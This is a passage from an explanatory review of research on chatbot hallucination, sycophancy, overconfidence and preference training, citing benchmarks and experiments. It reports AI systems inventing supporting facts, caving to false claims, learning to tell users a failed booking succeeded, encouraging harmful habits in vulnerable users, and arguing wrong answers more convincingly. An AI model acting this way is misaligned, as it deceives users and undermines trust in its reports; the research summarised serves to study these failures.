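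Kalai and colleagues also tested how scores affect the appeal of a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models in February 2026. The published scores imply the following rates, give or take a point for rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
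|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut Gemini's errors by about two thirds but also lowered its accuracy by ten points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. If scoring deducted one point per error, the safeguard would raise Gemini's score from 43 to 52 and would raise the other three models' scores as well.

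### How often models abstain

OpenAI had made the same point in 2025 with two of its own models. Kalai and colleagues reported that on SimpleQA, the older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Judged by accuracy alone, the older model ranks higher by two points, although it made almost three times as many errors.

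The comparison also weakens the grading argument a little. OpenAI released the newer model even though it scored lower on accuracy, so leaderboards don't force developers to release models that guess. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, and they place much of the responsibility on benchmarks rather than on the companies that choose what to optimise.

A later run of the same comparison shows that an instruction about scoring can easily change how often a model abstains. GPT-5-mini first got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the remaining 63.2%. When the researchers told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered almost everything and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Roughly one in eleven of the additional answers was right. The weights were the same in both runs, so the extra errors came from a lower threshold for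 answering, not from a loss of knowledge.

Lowering the threshold seems easier than raising it to the right level. When the question included a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models in the table above abstained too rarely and ended with negative scores. A program that answered "I don't know" every time would have scored zero and beaten them. Stating the penalty doesn't help much if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

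Some newer tests penalise errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, reports a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses a similar index in AA-Omniscience, a test of expert-level knowledge. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the 40 models tested when AA-Omniscience launched scored above 0, and that Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13.

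In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 43. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 24% incorrectly and left about 9% unanswered. It therefore gave a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Most of its advantage over earlier models probably comes from knowing more.

Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions it fails to get right. The blog Live in the Future lists rates for several models from earlier in 2026, including 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The companies face the same leaderboards, so these large differences suggest that a developer's own choices matter a great deal. GPT-5.5's 86% applies only to the 43% of questions it failed to get right, so it answered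 about 37% of all questions wrongly. It got 57% right, which means it gave about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The blog puts this ratio at 1.5 because it mistakenly divides 86% by 57%.

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the September ranking, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues had argued that it may be easier for a small model to detect its limits. A model with no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that a model is useful.

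### Familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, arrives at a guess or a refusal, which test scores can't show. They traced which parts of the model's internal computation influenced others.

IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* explains that Claude refuses unfamiliar questions by default, but when it recognises a name, other parts of the computation become active and override the refusal. This works well for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, because Claude recognises the name and also has the facts.

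The override can also switch off the refusal by mistake. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to trigger the override even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. The model then produces a plausible answer. On this account, a model is most likely to hallucinate when it recognizes a name but has learned little about the person or thing, because a completely unknown name would leave the refusal in place.

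The philosopher-style objection that models don't really "know" anyone is beside the point here, since the claim concerns only which signals suppress which outputs. 

Paul Jorion's blog raises a more serious objection by offering a simpler explanation, that language models never say "I don't know" unless taught to, and otherwise just produce the most fluent continuation. This is probably true of base models, and it may explain why the refusal had to come from later training. Unlike the tracing, though, it doesn't explain why the same trained model declines a question about one name and invents an answer about another.

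The mechanism fits the grading argument reasonably well. A weaker signal of familiarity may be enough to switch off the refusal when training rewards answers than when it rewards abstention. Nobody has shown this link directly, and the tracing covers one small model from 2024.

### Testing the theory on the date

The theorem about rare facts does not explain well why a chatbot gets the year wrong. Training text constantly mentions the then-current year, so hardly any of these mentions are one-offs, and the theorem's bound falls to zero, as it does for capital cities. The chatbot gets the year wrong because the year it learned in training is out of date.

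The theorem also assumes that a valid statement stays valid and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text. "The year is 2022" was true when people wrote it but had become false by the time Bing's chatbot made the claim. Kalai and colleagues don't discuss errors about the date, but they list a mismatch between training text and later use as a separate source of error, without deriving a bound for it. They also exclude errors that nobody can detect from the prompt and response alone, such as a wrong year when the prompt contains no date. Mohsin and colleagues likewise list outdated data separately from rare facts.

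If the context does contain the date, a false year contradicts the prompt. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with a model that miscounts the letters in a word the user has just typed. They attribute the miscount to the model being poorly suited to the task. Bing's claim that February 2023 came before December 2022 may be the same kind of error.

The grading argument applies more easily to questions about the date. A model without a date in its context can't know the year, but on a right-or-wrong test it scores best by naming the most likely one. If it is 30% sure the year is 2025, answering "2025" earns 0.3 points on average, while explaining that it has no clock earns nothing.

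However, a model can learn to name a year without any such test. In van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, OLMo 2 1B settled on 2023 while it was only imitating example answers, before anyone scored its accuracy. The developers may have chosen those examples with benchmarks in mind, but the model learned the habit through imitation alone. If the 60% probability it gave 2023 were also its chance of being right, a test that gave 1 point for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one would make the answer worth −0.6 points on average, and the model should abstain.

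Penalties help less when a model is confident in something outdated. Suppose old text leads it to put a 99% probability on a film not having come out. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, the expected score for saying so is still 0.9 points by the model's estimate, so the penalty gives it no reason to abstain. Asking it twice wouldn't help either, since both answers would probably agree. To correct this, developers would need to train models on questions whose answers changed after the cutoff and penalise the outdated answers, so that the models become less confident about anything recent. The benchmarks discussed here grade only a first answer, so a model can score well on them whatever it does when a user objects.

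## Why a model defends a wrong answer or gives up a right one

The film *Good Will Hunting* has no scene that refers to Hitler. According to the Rochester Institute of Technology news item *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a chatbot will most likely say so when a user first asks, but many change their answer after a nudge and confidently describe such a scene. A member of the research group wrote in Stuff (2026) that a model may also defend such an invention when someone challenges it with facts.

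A single habit seems unlikely to explain both failures. A habit of agreeing with users would not explain why a chatbot refused to accept that the year was 2023, nor would a habit of sticking to its answers explain the invented scene. Experiments suggest that models favour answers they have already given but also give too much weight to contradiction. Whether a model keeps its answer depends on how confident it was, who objects, and what else is in the context.

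### Justifying an answer already given

Once a model has given an answer, it may make up facts to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked the ChatGPT and GPT-4 of that time whether certain numbers were prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 10,733 was not prime because it was 3 × 3,577, which is actually 10,731. In a new session, the researchers asked whether 10,733 was divisible by 3, and GPT-4 correctly said no.

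"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" attributes such errors to the order in which a model writes. People usually put "yes" or "no" before the explanation, and so did GPT-4 in 96% of its replies and ChatGPT in 98%. The model has to choose that word in a single calculation, which is not enough to test whether a number is prime. Once it has written "No", the likely continuation is a pair of factors. If the number is prime, no such factors exist, so the model invents them.

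The researchers asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 questions, 500 each about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 answered 17% correctly and ChatGPT 40%. When the researchers presented the false claims in separate sessions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%.

The right answer to these checks was always "no", so a model with a bias towards "no" would have done well on them. This bias could explain the results for prime numbers, where the original error was also a "no". It can't explain the results for senators and flights, where the models first said "yes" to something false and then rejected the claim they had made to support it.

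Errors fell sharply when the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question. The models made no mistakes about senators, at most 10% about primes and at most 30% about flights. Kalai and colleagues doubt that writing one word at a time causes many false statements, but for questions like these it clearly mattered whether the reasoning or the answer came first. In 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, the reasoning included a claim that the model could separately identify as false.

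The invented factors resemble the changed year that Bing used to support its claim about the film. Newer models can stop following this pattern, as ChatGPT and Claude did when they corrected their claims about 2027.

### The effect of seeing its own answer

A model might keep to its answer because the answer was well founded in the first place. To separate this from a preference for its own words, researchers need to know what the model would do if it had forgotten its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this by editing the conversation, which is impossible with people:

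1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers calculated its confidence from the token probabilities.
2. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
3. The same prompt offered advice from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. This adviser did not exist.
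4. The model gave its final answer.

Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it provided no new information. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer.

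Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations, including that Gemma was merely copying its earlier answer. If it had been, it would have copied a wrong answer too. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and in some runs replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. A model can therefore reject what looks like its own answer if the mistake is obvious enough.

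When Gemma was told that the earlier answer came from another model of similar size, its preference for keeping a visible answer disappeared. It changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the best evidence that the effect depends on the answer being the model's own, rather than just on its being in the context.

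In an ordinary chat, the chatbot's earlier replies remain in the context and are marked as its own. A user who can't resolve a disagreement with the chatbot may therefore do better to paste the disputed reply into a new conversation and ask whether it is right. However, Kumaran and colleagues worked with multiple-choice questions and said their account still needed testing on free-form conversations.

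### Repeated claims

The same false claim may appear many times in a long argument. *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation* (2024) describes prompts that contained a piece of false information one, two, five or ten times before a question. All four models tested became more certain of their wrong answers when the false information was repeated more often.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes such effects to associations that models learn in training. A mention of *The Lion King* makes a model more likely to continue with "Elton John", even where that is wrong. A false premise or a series of wrong answers can make another wrong answer more likely in the same way.

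*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (November 2026) describes an experiment that removed repeated claims from a conversation. Several AI agents had to schedule a meeting through shared message boards, and hostile agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the agent again. With the complete conversation in its context, the agent gave the false answer 58% of the time. After the researchers removed the messages that their method identified as supporting the claim, false answers fell to 2% and correct answers rose from 18% to 80%.

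Removing only the most important message left 50% of the answers false, because the remaining copies still supported the claim. Something similar may happen when a user refutes one sentence but the chatbot has already made the same claim in four replies.

Repetition might also explain why Bing kept using phrases such as "Please trust me" and later "Trust me on this one". A language model tends to continue patterns in its context, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. This is only a plausible guess, because the two experiments repeated claims supplied by others and measured the answers. They did not test whether a model becomes more likely to repeat its own phrases.

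### Giving up a correct answer

Kumaran and colleagues' fictitious adviser also revealed the opposite failure. Suppose a model has confidence $p$ in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, its new confidence should be

$$p' = \frac{(1-a)\,p}{(1-a)\,p + a\,(1-p)}$$

With 80% confidence and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, this gives 0.24/0.38, or 63%. The model should be less sure but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far too readily when its first answer was hidden:

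| Adviser's stated accuracy | A model following Bayes' rule switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking because, on a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice had close to the correct effect. Kumaran and colleagues think plain sycophancy would have exaggerated both effects, although they suggest that training on human feedback may have contributed to the result.

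After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 39% of the time when it could see its first answer and 85% of the time when it couldn't. With the first answer visible, its final confidence was only about 9 points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden, so the two biases had largely cancelled out. A more persistent user or a longer record of the model's own claims could easily shift the balance in either direction.

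A University of Arizona study in *Scientific Reports* tested how models respond to repeated false statements. Financial Express reports that the researchers gave seven models 100 such statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them up to 50 times. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of them at first but had accepted 18 by the end. In 34 of the 100 sequences, it went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim. Under repetition, models affirmed false statements at rates ranging from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5.

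Kelley adds in *Study*, the university's own account, that all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics. Four of them corrected all the false replies when given a second chance, in new conversations according to Financial Express. As in the work on snowballing, the models could recognise the errors outside the original conversation.

Models gave way much more readily in a test of climate questions that University College London ran for UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency. UNESCO presented the results at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, all 15 models endorsed false claims after repeated objections. Their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, from about 90% on neutral questions.

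Press reports differ on what the most quoted figure, eight in ten, measures. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK reports that, when models gave in, they did so at the first objection eight times out of ten. The second reading is more likely. If models had abandoned eight in ten of their correct answers, accuracy would have fallen from 90% to about 18%. The reported drop was smaller and suggests that they abandoned a little over a third.

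A model that can solve a problem may still agree that a correct answer is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) covers statics, the study of forces in structures at rest, and includes a test in which a student submits correct work but insists that it is wrong. Three open-weight models gave in on 35% of the tasks they could solve themselves, with rates from 20% for MiniMax-M3 to 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The models differed more in how well they resisted the student than in how well they solved the problems.

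### Memory against a supplied document

A user's objection can conflict with what a model learned in training, and so can a document or a search result. Developers often want the model to give way to the document or search result. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that giving way to a user and giving way to a source are cases of one process, in which a model revises its answer in response to new information.

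In one study, researchers took exam questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it was the user's own opinion, and more often as the stated accuracy of the source rose. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

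Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer barely changed how often it followed the user. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that the model isn't just trying to please. The result fits their account, but a model that picked up a habit of agreeing during training might well keep it when a prompt says the user isn't watching.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a user who merely reported a tool's result influenced most of the models they tested nearly as much as the tool itself did. They did not test Gemini, but their finding makes it somewhat less likely that training models to distrust material from users is a general explanation for cases like Gemini's rejection of Karpathy's articles.

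Whether a model accepts a claim depends on the claim's content as well as its source. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral questions, found that models moved towards other views only when those views were close enough to their own, and how close varied by model. The more capable models resisted a majority but yielded to a unanimous group. Models may respond to factual claims in a similar way. The invented scene in *Good Will Hunting* was easy to accept, perhaps because references to Hitler are common in films, whereas very few people would expect to read that US forces had captured a president.

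A model is more likely to follow a document if the topic is obscure, the source looks reliable and the claim is close to what its training text would suggest. It is more likely to follow its training if it was already very confident and the claim is far-fetched.

### Why true news can look like a trick

For most far-fetched claims, following the training is the right choice. The difficulty is that a surprising true event looks much the same to a model as a fabricated one. Suppose a model's training text leads it to put the chance of Maduro's capture at 1 in 10,000. A user then supplies news articles that are 100 times more likely to turn up in the conversation if the capture happened than if it didn't. (Both numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 100:

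$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 100 \approx \frac{1}{100}$$

The articles have made the capture 100 times more likely, but its probability is still only about 1%, so fiction, a test or a hoax is a better explanation. Five more articles from the same user would add little, since someone willing to forge one might forge them all. This reasoning can lead a model to treat even detailed evidence as a detailed forgery, as Gemini 3 did.

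The calculation is correct, but its inputs are wrong for a model with an old cutoff. Many unlikely things happen over a year or two, and users tend to ask about the ones that did. A model should therefore give more weight to a report of an astonishing event when the report concerns the period after its cutoff. An independent search would also be much stronger evidence than another document from the same person. Models may not actually do this calculation, and Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's revisions did not follow Bayes' rule.

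Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a revision is justified depends on the support available at the time, not on whether it turned out to be correct. By this standard, some insistence is excusable, since a model without a date in its context has only the user's word that the year is 2023, and a user can be wrong. But the standard doesn't excuse Bing, which had already given the right date, or ChatGPT in April 2026, which could have allowed for its training cutoff before it dismissed CNN and Al Jazeera.

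### Fixing one failure can worsen the other

If a model's tendencies to follow users and to follow evidence depend on the same process, a developer who weakens one tendency may weaken both. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer when it came from a user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy. On half the questions, the suggested answer was right and the model's own answer was wrong.

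| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 also ignored most suggestions from the trustworthy source, including ones that would have corrected its mistakes. It would look much better in a test that measured only sycophancy. Opus 5 may have been more confident in its first answers, so the researchers also compared individual models with and without system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and didn't mention any other source. With these prompts, the models followed both the user and other sources less, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models).

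In open-weight models, researchers zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. Other abilities remained largely intact, but the models became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

Retraining could easily have the same effect. If the user is wrong in every training example where they object, a model can score perfectly by ignoring objections. That model would reject false claims about the climate, but it would also reject a correct statement that the year had changed.

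Some tests of sycophancy reward stubbornness. In one test in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a user responds to an answer with "I don't think that's right", and any change of answer counts as sycophancy, even if the new answer is better. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never changed its answer, while Llama 3.1 did so most often. Some models changed their answers less when they wrote out their reasoning first, but this had little effect on others.

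Better tests check whether a model keeps a right answer under misleading persuasion and whether it gives up a wrong one after a valid correction. Tan, Chen and Lee (2025) tested models in both kinds of conversation in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult exam questions was only 27% under sustained misleading persuasion.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same questions to measure both sycophancy and stubbornness. The model sees each question alone, with a user's unsupported claim, with a passage of text, or with both. In the hardest version, the model's training, the user and the passage each supply a different answer. The researchers deliberately make the passage false, often by replacing a name in it, but the model is supposed to follow it and counts as stubborn if it keeps the true answer. The benchmark can therefore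 measure whether a model uses a document, but not whether it can tell a forged document from surprising news.

He and colleagues also tried to fix both failures together without retraining. Their method asks the model to identify which parts of its input are pressure and which are relevant information. While the model writes its answer, the software reduces the influence of the pressure and increases that of the relevant information. When all three answers conflicted, the method raised the share of cases in which Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage from 44% to 58%, and cut the share in which it followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%. The share of answers that followed neither rose slightly, from about 34% to 36%, so the method mainly made the model less likely to adopt the user's answer and did not clearly make it less likely to stick to its own.

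The method also depends on telling pressure and information apart, which is fairly easy when the pressure is a bare opinion and the information is a written passage. But when Bing's user said that a phone showed 2023, the message was both an impatient user's objection and the best evidence in the conversation that the chatbot had the wrong year.

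## Training for approval and persuasion

How a model responds to a correction depends partly on what its developers rewarded in post-training. For most questions they can't reward truth directly, because someone would have to check every answer. Instead, they reward answers that people approve of, and people may approve of an answer because it sounds confident.

Critics say this training makes models sound more certain, makes them more convincing when they are wrong, and makes them aim to convince. These claims are easy to confuse. Experiments support the first two, though mostly in small models. The claim that training makes models aim to convince has much weaker support.

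### From comparisons to a score

People first compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They are too slow to judge every answer a model gives during training, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score $R$. The scores should predict how often people prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

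Suppose 73% of raters prefer "The film isn't out yet" to "It may be out by now, so check the listings". The formula gives 73% when one answer scores one point more than the other, so the reward model learns to score the first answer about one point higher. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. Whether the film is actually out affects this training only if the raters looked it up.

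*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers but train on the score, which imitates the raters' judgments and so reproduces their flaws. The paper cites earlier studies in which raters approved of flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

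### Sounding surer

The best-known early evidence is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, but they matched much less closely afterward. OpenAI did not say which part of post-training was responsible.

Training on human feedback can also make a model more truthful. In the same report, GPT-4 did much better after this training on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with tempting false answers. OpenAI also warned that the training could make a model hedge too much on harmless requests. Presumably, the training pushes a model towards whatever the raters favour, which may be caution on some topics and confidence on others.

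OpenAI measured token probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues' less controlled comparison suggests that post-training also worsens the calibration of stated confidence.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of overconfidence in the reward models used for training. They took pairs of answers from a benchmark, one better and one worse, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to each. When two answers were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score. This is reasonable for good answers, but the models did the same for bad ones. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the reward models preferred the worse answer far more often than they did without the scores.

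A chatbot can exploit such a reward model by always rating its confidence 9 or 10. In two pairs of models that Leng and colleagues compared, confidence scores varied before preference training but were mostly high afterward.

Leng and colleagues also write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but their own results for Meta's Llama 3 8B don't support this. Its calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a set of school maths problems where the model wrote out its reasoning, for example, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 and accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. The error would then have fallen because the model was right more often, even though it was also slightly more confident.

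One of the remedies that Leng and colleagues tried changes the score during training. The software removes the confidence number $s$ (from 0 to 1) from the answer, scores the rest as $\hat r$, compares this with a running average $\bar r$, and adjusts the reward:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

An answer that scores one point above average earns an extra 0.8 if the model claimed 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it claimed 10%. For an answer one point below average, the bonus and penalty swap. On a test of everyday reasoning, this adjustment cut Llama's calibration error from 0.173 to 0.046 and left its accuracy about the same.

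The model's stated confidence fell to a more suitable general level, but it still gave users little indication of which answers to doubt. On a measure of how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, the model's score rose only from 0.582 to 0.584. The remedy also relies on the reward model to identify good answers, so a false answer that raters like would still get a bonus for confidence.

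### More convincing when wrong

A model can sound more confident without fooling anyone, so Wen and colleagues tested whether people became worse at spotting a model's errors after the model went through preference training.

The study used two small models. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

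The researchers trained the reading model once on people's ratings of similar arguments and once on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
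|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models got hardly any more answers right. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the change.

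When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

After training, the wrong answers were better argued. The reading model had sometimes begun by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to catch. Now its arguments were consistent, and the statistics it invented were more relevant to its answer. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

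The reading results are stronger than the programming results. Only ten students judged the programs, the programming result barely reached statistical significance, and the reward was a stand-in for human approval. But the reading evaluators had only three minutes, too little to study a passage of that length, so they had to rely on the model's argument. A user who disagrees with a chatbot about the year can check much more easily, so the results apply better to questions that a user can't quickly look up. Raters are also most likely to reward wrong answers to those questions.

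### Claims that stop following the evidence

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the models may simply have picked the wrong answer and argued for it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would make a claim that its own information didn't support. The title borrows a philosopher's term for speech that disregards the truth.

They put a model in the role of a shopping assistant. The customer wants a certain feature, such as 5G, and the assistant has private information about the cheapest product. This information lists the feature as present, lists it as absent, or doesn't mention it. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after training aimed at immediate user satisfaction:

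| Feature in the assistant's information | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information didn't mention the feature, the untrained model expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of cases and the trained one in only 9.7%. This is stronger evidence than the calibration studies provide that training makes a model sound surer, because it concerns what the model told the customer. The odds of a false or unsupported claim rose about 21-fold when the feature was not mentioned and 16-fold when it was absent, so the problem was worse when the model lacked information, as chatbots usually do about events after their knowledge cutoff.

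To measure how far a model's claims depart from its own estimates, Liang and colleagues devised a "Bullshit Index". They ask the model a multiple-choice question and take the probability of its answer as its belief. Then they compute the correlation $r$ between these beliefs and the model's claims, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0:

$$\text{index} = 1 - |r|$$

Suppose an assistant gives four products a 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% probability of having 5G (invented numbers). It could tell the customer several different things:

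| What it claims | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The first two have 5G, the others don't | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The first and last have 5G, the others don't | 0 | 1 |
| The last two have 5G, the others don't | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The assistant in the top row reports its beliefs, while the middle one makes claims unrelated to its beliefs. The bottom one says the opposite of what it believes. This gives the same low index as the top row, so the researchers also check the sign of the correlation.

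After the training, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less likely to report the information it had about the products accurately, though that information had not become much less reliable. User satisfaction still rose, and over 80% of replies got the top rating.

The index would miss some confident falsehoods. It stays low when a model states an outdated fact to which it assigns a high probability, because the claim matches the model's belief. A chatbot that gives the right date and then changes it to win an argument seems more like a case the index could detect, but nobody has the probabilities needed to calculate the index for Bing.

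The large effects also come from shopping scenarios, where an honest answer would often disappoint the customer. Four kinds of misleading language became 27% to 58% more common there after training, compared with only about 8% to 10% in a broader test with 100 assistant roles. Another model labelled the language, and human judges agreed so little about these categories that small differences are weak evidence.

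### Feedback from users

Paid raters are at least asked to judge an answer, while users may click thumbs-up just because it pleased them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on such clicks. They trained Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users.

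In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket. The booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot sees. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, and over several rounds of training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged the trip instead, or kept asking for details as if it had not tried to book yet.

In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage the habits in those users and gave the others suitable advice. Tests of average behaviour could easily miss this. Adding safety training or having another model filter the training conversations helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler forms of manipulation.

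Real users may not behave like these simulated ones. The researchers concede that one of their four scenarios was unrealistic. They also gave the vulnerable users backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to identify than vulnerable people would be in real life. The experiments show that training can produce manipulation when feedback rewards it, but they don't measure how often commercial chatbots have learned to manipulate users.

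In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a public update that had made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too flattering and agreeable. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* quotes the company's admission that the update had pleased users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", among other things. OpenAI had not noticed the problem before the launch.

The withdrawal shows that a leading developer can release a sycophantic model by accident. CBS News gives no details of the training, so its report doesn't establish which reward caused the sycophancy. OpenAI later said that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company retired GPT-4o in 2026.

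A chatbot can also please users by contradicting them. CBS News reported on Micky Small, a writer whom ChatGPT had promised a meeting with her soulmate. When Small asked whether the soulmate was real, ChatGPT answered that the soulmate was "not imaginary". Small said she had wanted to believe it. The chatbot was sycophantic in agreeing with her hopes and insistent when she doubted them. The first promised meeting failed in April and a second failed about a month later, so the withdrawn update probably doesn't fully explain the chatbot's behavior.

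### Persuasion gained and accuracy lost

Some researchers have optimised models for persuasion itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims, and had professional fact-checkers review a sample of its ratings. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

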